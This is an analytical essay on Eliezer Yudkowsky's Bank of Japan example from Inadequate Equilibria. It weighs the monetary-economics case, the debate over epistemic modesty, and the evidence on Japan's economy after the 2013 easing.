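# Yudkowsky's Bank of Japan example and the case for trusting one's own judgement over experts

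## What Yudkowsky claimed about the Bank of Japan

Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when a person can reasonably expect to know better than experts and established institutions. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory, opens with the example of the Bank of Japan, Japan's central bank. He is not an economist, but he had come to believe from reading economics blogs, especially the economist Scott Sumner's, that the bank was creating far too little money and that this made Japan much poorer. The bank reversed its policy in April 2013, and Yudkowsky holds that the growth that followed showed that the bloggers were right.

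Yudkowsky tells the story to attack what he calls "modest epistemology". In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's first chapter, Yudkowsky (2017) uses this name for a family of arguments that one should be very hesitant to trust one's own reasoning when experts or most people disagree. A modest reader of the same blogs would look for reasons why the bank was wiser than it seemed. Perhaps an ageing population made growth impossible, or the government's debt made even slight inflation dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks the reader could instead weigh the critics' case, find it convincing and believe it.

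### The footnote, the friend and the announcement

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is a technical report on how fast a machine intelligence might improve itself. For the report, Yudkowsky wanted a growth rate for a country too advanced to grow by importing other countries' inventions. Japan was the obvious choice because he thought its technology was the most advanced in the world. He says in the book that he passed over Japan because he considered its monetary policy "utterly deranged".

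The footnote is much milder. Yudkowsky compares China, growing at about 8% a year, with Australia, growing at about 3%, and explains that Japan's growth "has probably been hampered by Japanese monetary policy". He picked Australia because Sumner liked its policy. The footnote doesn't include the phrase "utterly deranged", though he may have been blunter in the draft he showed to friends. The final text also has a last-modified date of 13 September 2013, five months after the bank changed course, so we can't tell from it how confident he was beforehand. The evidence for that is his own recollection in 2017.

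A friend whom Yudkowsky calls "John", and describes as one of the most careful thinkers he knows, objected to the draft and asked how Yudkowsky claimed to know this. John could think of plenty of other reasons for a slump, including a shrinking and ageing population, few women in work, and heavy regulation of product markets. He later added that macroeconomists have little data and predict poorly. Yudkowsky calls the question "very reasonable" and reports that John himself rejects modest epistemology. John was asking for evidence rather than telling Yudkowsky to defer.

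Less than a month later, on 4 April 2013, the bank announced "quantitative and qualitative monetary easing". The decision came at its first policy meeting under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and reversed the caution of his predecessor, Masaaki Shirakawa, as International Business Times' *Bank Of Japan, With New Leader Haruhiko Kuroda, Launches Huge Monetary Stimulus* reported. According to the Bank of Japan's *Introduction of the "Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing"* (2013), the aim was 2% inflation within about two years, after nearly 15 years of falling prices. Yudkowsky writes that real growth was then 2.3%, whereas the earlier trend had been downward.

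Yudkowsky describes the plan as a doubling of Japan's "money supply", as did journalists at the time, for instance in DW's *Economic kick-start for Japan* (2013). The bank actually committed to doubling the monetary base, which consists of cash plus the deposits that commercial banks keep at the central bank. The base was to grow from 138 trillion yen at the end of 2012 to 270 trillion at the end of 2014. The money supply in the usual sense is mostly the deposits that households and firms hold at commercial banks, and it need not double when the base does. The bank projected that nearly all the new money would start out in commercial banks' deposits with it, which would rise from 47 to 175 trillion yen, while banknotes would rise only from 87 to 90 trillion.

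When John raised his objection, Japan's elected government already roughly agreed with Yudkowsky. Shinzo Abe had become prime minister in late 2012 after campaigning partly on monetary policy, and in January 2013 the bank had issued a joint statement with his government committing itself to the 2% target. Yudkowsky may well have formed his view years earlier, but the chapter gives no date for it.

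### How a shortage of money could hold back output

It is not obvious why creating money should make a country produce more. A central bank creates base money by buying assets, usually government bonds, with newly created deposits. It normally does this to steer the overnight interest rate, at which banks lend to one another. Cheaper credit encourages people to borrow and spend. The Bank of Japan targeted this rate until April 2013, when, as BIS's *Monetary policy easing in Japan* (2013) notes, it switched to targeting the monetary base. The rate was already close to zero and could not go much lower, since anyone can earn zero by holding cash.

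Economists write the link between money and output as an identity:

M × V = P × Y

M is the quantity of money, V (velocity) is the number of times a year that the average yen buys something newly produced, P is the price level, and Y is real GDP, the total output of goods and services with price changes removed. P × Y is nominal GDP, total output at current prices. If nominal GDP rises by 3% and prices rise by 2%, the country has produced about 1% more. The identity M × V = P × Y is true by definition, so it doesn't determine what happens when M goes up. Prices may rise, output may rise, or people may hold the extra money, in which case V falls and P and Y stay the same.

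The argument that output will rise rests on sticky wages, meaning wages that employers are slow to cut. In *Frequently Asked Questions for Central Banks Undershooting Their Inflation Target*, a dialogue with an imaginary central banker, Yudkowsky gives the example of an employer who would sooner fire one person than negotiate a 5% pay cut with twenty. So when total spending falls short, people lose their jobs and factories stand idle, whereas in a frictionless economy all wages and prices would drop. More money brings those people and factories back to work, and after that, further money only raises prices. A monetary cure should therefore produce a period of catch-up growth, not permanently faster growth.

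Deflation, a sustained fall in prices, makes the shortage worse. In *Japan proved printing money can be a great idea. Here's why*, a newspaper article that Yudkowsky cites as his update on Japan, O'Brien (2017) explains that falling prices reduce incomes but not debts. Debts become harder to repay, so consumers spend less and firms invest and hire less. People are also slower to spend cash because it gains value as prices fall.

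### What Sumner's school recommended

Sumner is the best-known member of a school called market monetarism, which judges monetary policy by nominal GDP growth and market forecasts rather than by interest rates, because the same rate can be loose in one country and tight in another. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky gives the example of an imaginary country with 100% inflation, where a loan at 10% is very cheap. Japan had near-zero inflation, heavy saving and an ageing population, so the rate that would balance its economy was probably below zero, and a rate of 1% could be tight. On this account, the ageing population that John cites is part of the monetary explanation, because it is one reason a policy that looked loose could have been tight.

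In the dialogue, Yudkowsky argues that a central bank with inflation below target should create more money, and more again if that fails. It should judge whether it has done enough by the inflation that bond prices imply, not by its own economists' forecasts, because traders lose money when they are wrong in the same direction year after year. The bank can buy bonds with the new money and sell them back later if it overshoots, and it can't run out because the money is electronic. He reasons that a quadrillion new dollars would surely raise prices, so some smaller amount must be enough.

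The subtler part of Yudkowsky's advice is that the bank should make up for missed inflation targets. Suppose a doughnut costs $1.00 and the bank aims for 2% inflation, which implies $1.02 next year and $1.04 the year after. Inflation turns out to be 1%, so the doughnut costs $1.01. If the bank then aims for 2% again, it is aiming for $1.03 instead of $1.04, which in effect tightens its policy. If inflation is 1% every year, the doughnut costs about $1.10 after ten years instead of $1.22, and people who expect this hold on to their money. Yudkowsky wants the bank to keep aiming for $1.04, which means roughly 3% inflation in the second year. He argues that it would be even better to replace the inflation target with a path for nominal GDP that rises by 5% a year, and to make up any shortfall in the same way.

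Sumner wrote on Econlib in November 2017 that the dialogue was probably the best single introduction to market monetarism on any blog. His praise is good evidence that Yudkowsky had understood the school, but much weaker evidence that the school is right, since Sumner is its leading member. The dialogue is also not a forecast about Japan. One of Sumner's readers dates the original Facebook post to 12 February 2016, almost three years after Kuroda's announcement, and Yudkowsky republished it in October 2017.

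Another reader, Matthew Waters, raised what is probably the most serious objection. When government bonds pay no interest, they are nearly identical to cash, so a central bank that swaps one for the other may change very little. People may hold the new money just as they held the bonds, so that V falls as fast as M rises. Sumner answered that a central bank that promises faster nominal GDP growth will need to buy fewer assets, because most of the effect comes from the promise.

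### Economists who had already made the criticism

Economists have long called Waters's difficulty the liquidity trap, and the academic criticism of the Bank of Japan started from it. In *Japan's Trap*, Krugman (1998) admitted that he and most other economists had tended to assume that printing money would cure a slump of this kind. In Japan it seemed not to. In *It's Baaack*, a longer paper for the Brookings Institution, Krugman (1998) gave an explanation that he later restated in *Japan: Still Trapped*. He argued that people expected the bank to behave responsibly and withdraw the new money as soon as prices began to rise, so the money changed nobody's expectations about future prices and nobody spent more. His remedy was for the bank to announce a deliberate policy of moderate inflation and convince people that it would follow through. Looking back in *Its baaack*, Krugman (2021) repeats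 his formula that the bank had to "credibly promise to be irresponsible".

This criticism of the bank differs slightly from the one in the dialogue. Krugman faulted the bank's promise, and thought that printing more money would have done little unless that promise changed. Yudkowsky also wants a credible commitment, but he thinks printing enough money would work without one. "Policy was too tight" can mean either criticism. In 1998 Krugman assumed that the interest rate that balances Japan's economy would some day return to a normal, positive level. He later revised that assumption in a piece that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reprinted in part. If the rate never returns to that level, a promise about what the bank will do after the trap ends becomes much less effective.

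Ben Bernanke, then a Princeton professor and later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, was harsher. In *Japanese Monetary Policy* (1999), he cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that Japan's real GDP was 4.6% below what the economy could produce, and argued that the true loss might be significantly larger. He asked in his subtitle whether this was "A Case of Self-Induced Paralysis?" and concluded that it largely was. He proposed, among other things, pushing down the value of the yen, and he accuses the Bank of Japan of stonewalling on this in a passage that Sumner quotes in *Rooseveltian Resolve*. The bank had replied that it had no legal authority over the yen, that it could not weaken the currency anyway, and that politics ruled out any large fall.

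Sumner openly drew on this work, and in *The Bernanke/Sumner explanation for the crash of 2008* he called Bernanke's paper "a gold mine". So when Yudkowsky sided with a blogger, he was also indirectly siding with some of the world's most respected macroeconomists.

Bernanke's position changed, though. In *Some Thoughts on Monetary Policy in Japan*, a speech he gave in Tokyo on 31 May 2003 as a governor of the Federal Reserve, he called Japan's situation "enormously complex", with structural and fiscal problems as well as monetary ones (Bernanke, 2003). The economist Laurence Ball traces Bernanke's change of mind about what a central bank should do at zero interest rates to analysis that Federal Reserve staff presented in June 2003. Ball looks to the psychology of group decisions to explain why the analysis swayed Bernanke so strongly. An admirer of central banks could say instead that Bernanke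 had learned something that outsiders did not know.

### Four claims in one story

Yudkowsky's anecdote runs together four claims that could be true or false separately:

- (a) The Bank of Japan's policy before 2013 was too tight.
- (b) This cost Japan trillions of dollars in lost output.
- (c) What happened after April 2013 proved it.
- (d) Someone who was not an economist could know it beforehand.

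Krugman and Bernanke directly support (a) but offer almost no support for (c), since they wrote more than a decade too early. Yudkowsky gives no calculation for (b), though the order of magnitude is not absurd. Japan's annual output was somewhere between four and five trillion dollars around 2000, so a gap of 4.6% comes to roughly 200 billion dollars a year, or two trillion over a decade. But that assumes that the gap lasted and that monetary policy caused all of it. John's list of other causes is a serious objection here, because a country's money can be too tight even if most of its slow growth is due to something else.

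Growth of 2.3% after the announcement is not enough to establish claim (c), which also requires an estimate of how Japan would have done without the new policy.

The book's argument depends most on (d), and (d) does not follow from the other three, because a person can be right by luck. Yudkowsky calls the example "cherry-picked" before he tells it. He also concedes that the test is unfair from the modest point of view, because a government that finally takes an outsider's advice will tend to take the advice that already has the most prestige. He says he did not learn until he was writing the book that Nobel laureates had also criticised the bank. In 2013 he relied on the bloggers' record of predictions, as he remembered it, and on whether their reasoning made sense to him.

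## The theoretical argument for and against overruling the bank

Yudkowsky begins his argument that a non-economist could know better than the bank with a market he would never try to beat. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* he says that neither he nor his reader can predict a 5% move in Microsoft's shares over the next two months. Investment firms hire people with physics doctorates to price shares, pay them more when they do it well, and soon find out whether they were right. Thousands of traders can act on an error without anyone's permission. Someone who spots a systematic error of 1% can make a billion dollars by trading on it, and those trades correct the price. So an amateur who thinks a share is obviously too cheap is probably wrong. Yudkowsky limits this claim to the short-term prices of heavily traded shares relative to one another, which he thinks modern civilization estimates better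 than anything else.

### Why the bank's mistakes could last

An outsider who sees a central bank's mistake can't do the bank's job instead or make money from the insight. Only the Bank of Japan can decide how fast Japan's money supply grows, and its governors get no bonus if the economy grows by a trillion dollars. Yudkowsky imagines a cynical economist asking why he doesn't bet against Japanese shares. He replies that investors already know the policy is bad, so share prices reflect it. The mistake can therefore last for years without anyone passing up easy money.

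The book's term for this is "inexploitable". Yudkowsky gives the example of houses in a passage reproduced in Quotables' *What capitalism is good at* (2018). Some houses are overpriced, but nobody can profit by betting against them, so people who know they are overpriced don't bring the price down. The Japanese case is slightly different because the share prices may have been right and the policy wrong. An investor could still have profited by foreseeing that the bank would change course, but that would have required a forecast of Japanese politics as well as a view on monetary policy.

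Yudkowsky doesn't give enough support for his claim that investors agreed with him. Share prices would also have been low if Japan's trouble was its ageing population. Market reactions to the bank's announcements are better evidence. A commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty*, following Sumner, says that investors plainly expected Japan to do better when the bank printed more money and worse when it printed less. The commenter also raises the natural objection that the bank might have had information or political reasons that investors lacked. Looser money also tends to weaken the yen, which raises exporters' profits in yen whether or not Japan produces more.

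Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know why the bank erred. He says only that competence would not have surprised him and incompetence would not have surprised him much. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests a motive. Central bankers, he thinks, regard tight money as virtuous and loose money as reckless, so their reputations depend on the policy as well as the result. He illustrates this with invented payoffs:

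| | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Tight money | +10 | 0 |
| Loose money | +10 | −10 |

Suppose a banker thinks the chance of a boom is 20% with tight money and 50% with loose money. Tight money is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the banker, and loose money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. The banker therefore keeps money tight, though loose money would be far better for the country, and would switch only if the chance of a boom under loose money exceeded 60%. But this result depends entirely on the −10 the banker receives if loose money fails, and Alexander offers no evidence that Japanese central bankers feared blame more for failing with loose money than with tight money.

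In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts the incentive argument. He finds it plausible from the start that a random blogger could be right about the Bank of Japan, but he would not believe the same blogger about the price of IBM shares. He doubts, however, that bad outcomes usually need such an elaborate explanation. He says that in about two thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, the cause was one person who could have fixed the problem without losing anything and chose not to.

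I think the incentive argument shows that the bank could be badly wrong for a long time, but Yudkowsky's story depends on more than that. The argument applies equally to well-run central banks, and to Kuroda's committee as much as to Shirakawa's, since neither earned a bonus for growth. So it can't show which committee had the right policy. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this problem in the fourth chapter, where he warns that a sloppy cynic will find inadequacy everywhere, which is "the same as being blind". He expects the analysis to help mainly by removing blind trust in institutions, after which people can look at the evidence. For Japan, that evidence is the economic argument about wages, deflation and the liquidity trap.

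### Picking a side among experts

Yudkowsky did not work out that argument himself, and in the fourth chapter he says he didn't need to, because finding the correct expert in an existing dispute takes far less work than contributing something original to a healthy field. He compares it to picking which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race, rather than winning the race oneself. He thinks a person might substantially improve on civilization's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, after years of work each time, but can choose between disagreeing experts many times.

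Yudkowsky says he used three kinds of cue. He tried to follow the arguments, watched for a while to see whose near-term predictions were right, and looked for signs he had learned from experience to associate with correct contrarians. He gives the example of a critic who complains that a field is ignoring its own carefully gathered experimental evidence.

Some of these cues are much easier for a novice to check than others. Predictions are the easiest, as long as somebody wrote them down beforehand and counts the misses. Yudkowsky doesn't list the predictions that impressed him. The contrarian's complaint that the mainstream ignores the evidence is the least useful cue, because cranks make the same complaint.

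A novice can often tell whether an argument is coherent but will struggle to tell what it leaves out. Anyone could see that prices in Japan had been falling for years. It is much harder to judge whether the bank could have stopped this, and harder still to judge how much output Japan would have gained. Professional economists found it hard too. When the Kent Clark Center polled leading American economists about the Bank of Japan, several answered "uncertain", and Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale commented that the experts disagreed about the bank's role. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought that sufficiently extreme policies could have created inflation, but wrote "Perhaps" on whether that would have helped much.

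The runner analogy seems too generous to me, because spectators eventually see who crosses the line first, while macroeconomists can argue about a recession for decades. Yudkowsky admits that many people who search for a contrarian expert end up with a faith healer.

### The case for deferring

The simplest modest rule comes from Hal Finney, a software developer whom Yudkowsky quotes in *Inadequacy and Modesty*. Finney starts from the majority view on most subjects and leaves it only for good and convincing reasons, which must be more than his own opinion seeming sound to him. He argues that the average person would hold more accurate beliefs by following this rule, because it corrects for overconfidence. The rule gives little direct guidance about Japan, since most people have no opinion on Japanese monetary policy.

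A second argument is that the disagreement is symmetric. The bank's view looks wrong to Yudkowsky, so he may conclude that its economists reason badly, but they could conclude the same about him from his view. Neither side can tell from the disagreement alone who reasons better.

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) develops this into a much stronger position, arguing that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of any other equally capable person. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges and have discussed at length whether a tree is an oak. Adam still thinks the probability is 80%, and Beatrice thinks it is 40%. Oliver, who knows nothing about the tree, should say 60%, the average of the two. Over thousands of such disputes, he will make smaller errors by averaging than by always favouring one of them.

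Lewis argues that Adam should say 60% too. If Adam defended his 80% by citing the shape of the leaves, he would be counting them twice, because they are already part of the reason he said 80%. Averaging helps more when more people guess. If n people make independent guesses with a typical error of σ, the typical error of their average is σ/√n, so averaging 100 guesses cuts the error to a tenth. But economists who learned from the same textbooks may share the same mistakes, in which case their guesses aren't independent.

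When the others know more, Lewis thinks one should defer almost completely, as one would ignore a sundial when an atomic clock is available. In practice, one should find the relevant experts, believe what they agree on, and have little confidence in any answer when they disagree. Macroeconomics is one of his examples. If a layman studies it for some months and joins one camp, neither an outsider's view of the dispute nor the layman's own should change much.

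This is also a serious reply to the incentive argument, because showing that experts have bad incentives doesn't show that their critic will do better. Lewis asks such critics, "How are you better?" A drug company wants favourable trial results whether or not its drug works, but it gets them more easily if the drug does work, so its experts may still be more reliable than an intelligent amateur. And if one group of experts is hopeless, another may still know more than the amateur. For the Bank of Japan, that second group would be academic economists, many of whom agreed with Yudkowsky.

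The most awkward objection for Yudkowsky comes from Sumner, the blogger he trusted. In May 2016, Sumner wrote on Econlib that economists should develop their own views but, if made dictator, should carry out the consensus policy. A reader asked whether he would follow the consensus even if he ran the Federal Reserve and saw it about to repeat its mistakes of 2008, and he said he would. He explained that if he heard that some unnamed, lone economics blogger would get the power to overrule the Fed, he would think it a bad idea, and that learning he was the blogger shouldn't change his mind.

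Sumner was talking about using power, though, while Yudkowsky was only stating a belief in a footnote. Sumner also trusts market forecasts slightly more than experts, so his kind of modesty could still count against a central bank when markets disagreed with its policy. But he describes the consensus as both the best forecast and the right basis for policy, so it is hard to cite him in support of immodesty.

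### Yudkowsky's replies

In the sixth chapter, Yudkowsky tries to state precisely what modest people believe, and calls the result Rule M. It applies to everyone who thinks their way of forming beliefs is better than average. Some of them trust scripture and others use probability theory, and most say they are unlike the rest. Under Rule M, each person should take the group's average error rate as their own and ignore whatever sets them apart.

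He then derives two absurd results from Rule M. Dreamers often believe that they are awake. If a third of all the moments in which people believe this occur in dreams, Rule M implies that you should now give a 33% chance to being asleep. The second result concerns the first superintelligent machine. So far, he says, the agents who believed themselves far more intelligent than any human have been psychiatric patients, so by Rule M the machine should conclude that it is a patient too. Yudkowsky argues that good reasoners use all their evidence, including evidence about how they reason, and that following Rule M means ignoring most of it.

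These are good arguments against Rule M, but Lewis doesn't hold it. He gives more weight to people who are better informed or more intelligent, and he puts the probability that God exists at about 10% although most people are believers. He rejects giving an opinion extra weight just because it is one's own.

The dream example also differs from the bank example because being awake is usually quite unlike dreaming, while a layman convinced by a mistaken blogger may feel exactly like one convinced by a correct blogger. Feeling convinced is therefore almost no evidence that the blogger is right. Alexander makes a similar point on Slate Star Codex with three psychiatric patients who each believed they were Jesus. He imagines one citing a visit from an archangel and another citing a dove, special evidence that is worthless in each case.

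Alexander agrees that modesty can go too far. About half of Americans believe in creation, but it would be silly to conclude that evolution has a 50% chance of being false. He complains that Yudkowsky gives only vague advice about how to tell such cases from those where modesty is right. He also objects to Yudkowsky's demand that modest people show great achievements, because modesty mainly helps people by preventing mistakes. Alexander's father used to come out of sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share, and his family talked him out of it by pointing out that everyone who bought one regretted it. A mistake about Japan would have done Yudkowsky very little harm, since all he did with his opinion was use Australia's growth rate.

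Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent that they can't recover. He wanted to write a careful script for local discussion groups. She wanted to find volunteers, improvise a class and see what happened. He heard her out, trusted his own judgement, and spent about two months on a script that failed miserably. He says an outsider at the time would have thought he had the better record as a teacher.

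He learned that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. He now avoids disagreeing with her once she has heard his reasons and still isn't persuaded, and he treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly. So he and Lewis differ less than their rhetoric suggests. Both would defer to someone who has earned it, but Yudkowsky wants to have seen that particular person be right when he was wrong, while Lewis accepts general signs of expertise. The Bank of Japan had also heard its critics' reasons and remained unpersuaded, but it had presided over years of falling prices, so Yudkowsky had no comparable reason from experience to defer to it.

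### The objection from eminent critics

The most damaging objection may be that the example doesn't distinguish modesty from immodesty. A modest person who knew about Krugman, Bernanke and the other academic critics would also have doubted the bank. *Did the US cause the Great Japanese deflation?*, a post on Sumner's blog The Money Illusion, quotes a column from Junichiro Koizumi's time as prime minister, in the early 2000s, that describes unconventional monetary expansion as "almost orthodoxy" among economists who had thought seriously about Japan. One commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* recalls reaching the same conclusion as Yudkowsky by reading *The Economist* as a student and believing it, and calls the case "a win for epistemic modesty".

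Yudkowsky answers that this doesn't affect his main thesis. The bank kept to its policy even though famous economists had criticised it, standard theory explained its mistake, the government had pressed it to change, and trillions of dollars were at stake. He sees this as what an inadequate civilization looks like, and he thinks nobody should be surprised that an amateur could tell which critics were right.

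This is a reasonable defence of his view of institutions, but it does little to support his attack on modesty. Someone can believe that central banks make enormous mistakes and still think that laymen should follow the balance of expert opinion about when they have. His better defence is that in 2013 he hadn't yet heard of the Nobel laureates' criticism. A modest reader with the same information would have sided with the bank, or at least been much less sure that it was wrong, and Yudkowsky would consider that a mistake. But that reader could have corrected it with an afternoon's reading.

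The same chapter has a cleaner test, a case with no eminent critic. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression that ordinary light boxes didn't help, so he put up 130 bright LED bulbs at home for about $600, though he could find no study of the idea. She largely recovered the first winter and partly the next. This was a single patient without a control, but deferring to experts and trusting himself would have led to different actions.

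### Two groups of laymen

How sceptical a modest person should have been of Yudkowsky depends on which group they compare him with. One group is laymen who call a central bank deranged. It includes people who were sure that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases would cause high inflation, a claim that Sumner, on Econlib, counts among the foolish bets. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of this group are right. Yudkowsky also belongs to a second group, laymen who side with eminent critics of a central bank. Other eminent economists usually defend the bank, so suppose this group is right half the time.

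Calling a policy "utterly deranged" presumably requires being at least 90% sure it is wrong. As odds, 5% is 1 to 19, 50% is 1 to 1, and 90% is 9 to 1. To get from 5% to 90%, Yudkowsky would have needed evidence 171 times as likely if the bank was wrong as if it was right. Starting from 50%, he would have needed a factor of only 9. A good argument and a blogger with a solid record of predictions might supply a factor of 9, but a layman seems unlikely to get a factor of 171 from reading blogs.

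Both descriptions of Yudkowsky are true, which is the difficulty with arguments of this kind. Elsewhere in the book, he complains about "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the comparison group that suits it. In *Book review*, Bayesian Investor thinks this complaint shows Yudkowsky's overconfidence about what his opponents believe, and prefers the advice of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasters, to look at several comparison groups and combine them with the details of the case. Lewis concedes that choosing the right experts can require much of the personal judgement that modesty was supposed to replace.

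It seems sensible to use the narrowest group that fits, but Yudkowsky must have been able to identify it at the time. That rules out the laymen who side with eminent critics and leaves those who follow a blogger with a good record. Laymen in this remaining group are probably right more often than those who merely call a central bank deranged, but neither Yudkowsky nor Lewis says how often.

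## What Japan's economy did after 2013

Yudkowsky's only evidence from Japan is a comparison of real GDP, which he says was trending down before the bank changed course and grew by 2.3% afterwards. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a critic who broadly shares Sumner's views on monetary policy, checked this against the Japanese government's figures and concluded that there had been no downward trend. Real GDP had not been falling, except during the 2008 financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett could see no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over.

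Barnett also reviewed the O'Brien article that Yudkowsky cites. It gives no real GDP figures and relies mainly on falling unemployment, but Barnett found it hard to see any effect of the new policy on unemployment. The article also shows that more people of prime working age had or wanted jobs, but he thought this effect looked weak. Inflation stayed below the Bank of Japan's 2% target until 2022, apart from a jump in April 2014, when the government raised the consumption tax from 5% to 8%.

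Official accounts support Barnett on the main point. In *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy*, Himino (2025), a deputy governor of the bank, describes real GDP as growing steadily since 2004 except during the financial crisis and the pandemic. In *Abenomics*, Hausman and Wieland (2014) calculate that growth averaged 1.1% a year from 1993 to 2007 and −0.2% from 2008 to 2012. A trend measured from 2008 would therefore be falling, but that period includes the financial crisis and the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. A short recession in 2012 also made the following year look better. Hausman and Wieland's sequel, *Overcoming the Lost Decades?* (2015), puts growth from the end of 2012 to mid-2015 at 0.9% a year, slightly below the average before the crisis.

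### Sumner's reply

Sumner answered Barnett that the new policy did raise Japan's real GDP, but that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. He said that money is neutral in the long run, meaning that extra money raises only prices, but he saw substantial evidence of a temporary gain. Share prices rose as if investors expected growth, and unemployment fell well below its level in the small boom of 2006. Growth also held up better after the 2014 tax rise than after the previous one in the 1990s, even though the working-age population was growing more slowly. Sumner concluded that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Barnett roughly agreed and called a modest gain over several years plausible, but thought the book would lead readers to expect a much larger one.

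Adjusting for population makes a large difference. Hausman and Wieland count 87 million people aged 15 to 64 in 1995 and 81 million in 2010. Output per person of that age grew by 1.4% a year from 1993 to 2007, 0.4% from 2008 to 2012, and 2.4% from the end of 2012 to mid-2015. In that last period it grew by 1.8% a year in the United States and 1.1% in Germany. Japan did improve on this measure, but the measure overstates the improvement when people over 65 take jobs, as many did, because it includes their output but leaves them out of the population. Ueda (2024), Kuroda's successor as governor, says in *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy* that more women and older people entered the labour market as the economy improved.

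Nominal GDP, which Sumner's school cares about most, changed more clearly. Ueda says it rose by only 4% in total between 2000 and 2019. Barnett puts its growth from 2013 to 2017 at about 2% a year, or roughly 8% over the four years. Together, these figures imply that nominal GDP was lower in 2013 than in 2000. Part of the later rise came from the 2014 tax increase, which raised the prices counted in nominal GDP. Even so, total spending had stopped shrinking. The rise in nominal GDP doesn't show how much more Japan produced as a result.

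### Did the bank try the remedy?

Some of Barnett's readers defended Yudkowsky by arguing that his prediction depended on a policy the bank never carried out. He and Sumner wanted money loose enough to restore inflation, and inflation didn't return; consumer prices rose by 0.2% in the year to July 2015. Barnett replied that even a partial version of the policy can test the theory behind it, because if tight money had cost Japan trillions of dollars, partly correcting it should have had large and visible effects.

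Judging by Hausman and Wieland's figures, the Bank of Japan achieved about half the rise in expected inflation that its 2% target required. Between October 2012 and April 2013, the ten-year inflation rate implied by inflation swaps, contracts that pay out according to future inflation, rose from 0.3% to 1.1%. Professional forecasters expected 1.4%. Bond yields also fell slightly, so the ten-year real interest rate (the rate after subtracting expected inflation) dropped by 0.9 percentage points. Hausman and Wieland estimate that if people had fully believed in the target, the real rate would have fallen twice as far and the boost to output would have been about twice as big.

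Japan's monetary base grew from 25% of GDP at the end of 2012 to 57% in early 2015, but inflation was still far below target. This fits Krugman's criticism of the Bank of Japan better than Yudkowsky's. A large enough amount of money might have raised inflation to the target, as Yudkowsky argued, but the bank had already added money equal to about a third of a year's GDP.

The bank's earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. From 2001 to 2006 it also flooded commercial banks with deposits, then withdrew most of the excess. The public's money holdings barely responded, and the effect on output seems to have been small. After November 2012, the monetary base at first grew more slowly than it had in 2001, yet the public's money holdings grew faster. Hausman and Wieland interpret this as a sign that people now expected the expansion to last.

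Investors also seem to have wanted evidence that the bank would act. When the bank adopted the 2% target on 22 January 2013, with little sign of how it would get there, the Topix share index fell by 0.4% and the yen rose by 1% against the dollar. When Kuroda announced the huge purchases on 4 April, the Topix rose by 2.7% and the yen fell by 3.5%.

Yudkowsky's book presents Japan's growth in 2013 as confirmation of his diagnosis. But if the "never tried" defence is right and the bank never applied the remedy, that growth can't confirm the diagnosis.

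### What would have happened without the new policy

None of this shows how Japan would have done under the old policy. Hausman and Wieland estimated this for 2013 in two ways. The first used forecasts that professional economists made in December 2012, just before Abe took office. Those economists expected growth of 0.6% in 2013, and the actual figure, in the data available in early 2014, was 1.5%, or 0.9 percentage points higher. That difference may understate the effect of the new policy, because the forecasters already knew that Abe would probably win and had heard him call for "unlimited easing".

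The second method was to fit statistical models to Japan's past growth, inflation and bond yields and use them to forecast growth in 2013. The lowest forecast was −0.2%, which would mean that Abe's programme raised growth by 1.7 percentage points. The margins of error were large.

Both numbers measure Abenomics as a whole, including the government's extra spending. Hausman and Wieland put that spending at about 1% of GDP, so if each extra yen raised output by one yen, the spending alone could explain the lower estimate. They still credited monetary policy with up to one percentage point of growth, mainly because consumers had spent much more than forecasters expected. Among households with someone in work, real income after tax fell by 1.3% while real spending rose by 0.9%. Little of the government's money had gone to households. Lower real interest rates gave people a reason to buy sooner,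 but so did the coming tax rise, especially for cars and houses.

A year later, that part of the case looked weaker. In the 2015 paper, Hausman and Wieland reported that consumption had been flat over the whole Abenomics period. They found no visible benefit to the young or to indebted households, who should gain most from cheap credit. They also couldn't explain why imports had risen by more than 10% despite a much weaker yen. They called the real effects "modest" but still thought the benefits of the monetary policy probably exceeded its costs.

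The most detailed estimate comes from the Bank of Japan's review of 25 years of its own policy, published in December 2024. *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing* (Haba, Izawa and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the review, uses the bank's large model of the economy. The researchers ran the model on paths that interest rates and inflation expectations might have taken without the easing, then subtracted the result from what actually happened. They estimated that the easing raised real GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% and annual inflation by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on average from 2013 to mid-2023. Bloomberg's *Japan Stimulus Staved Off Years of Deflation, BOJ Study Says* (2024) describes a chart from the research in which prices fall from 2016 until around 2022 without the easing.

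The GDP figure means that Japan produced about 1.5% more in a typical year than it otherwise would have, not that it grew 1.5 points faster every year. Spread over a decade, that is less than 0.2 points of growth a year. Japan's growth had swung from 4.7% in 2010 to −0.5% in 2011, so the effect is too small to expect to see on a graph. Barnett's observation that the trend shows no break is therefore compatible with Sumner's view that the policy helped.

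It is harder to say how far to trust the estimate, because it depends heavily on the paths that the staff assumed for interest rates and expectations, and because the bank was evaluating its own policy. Hirata, Kaihatsu and colleagues (2024), also mostly bank staff, used a different method in *Effects and Side Effects of Unconventional Monetary Policy*. Using a statistical model and a single index of how loose policy was, they also found that the easing raised output and prices, but that it may have reduced commercial banks' profits.

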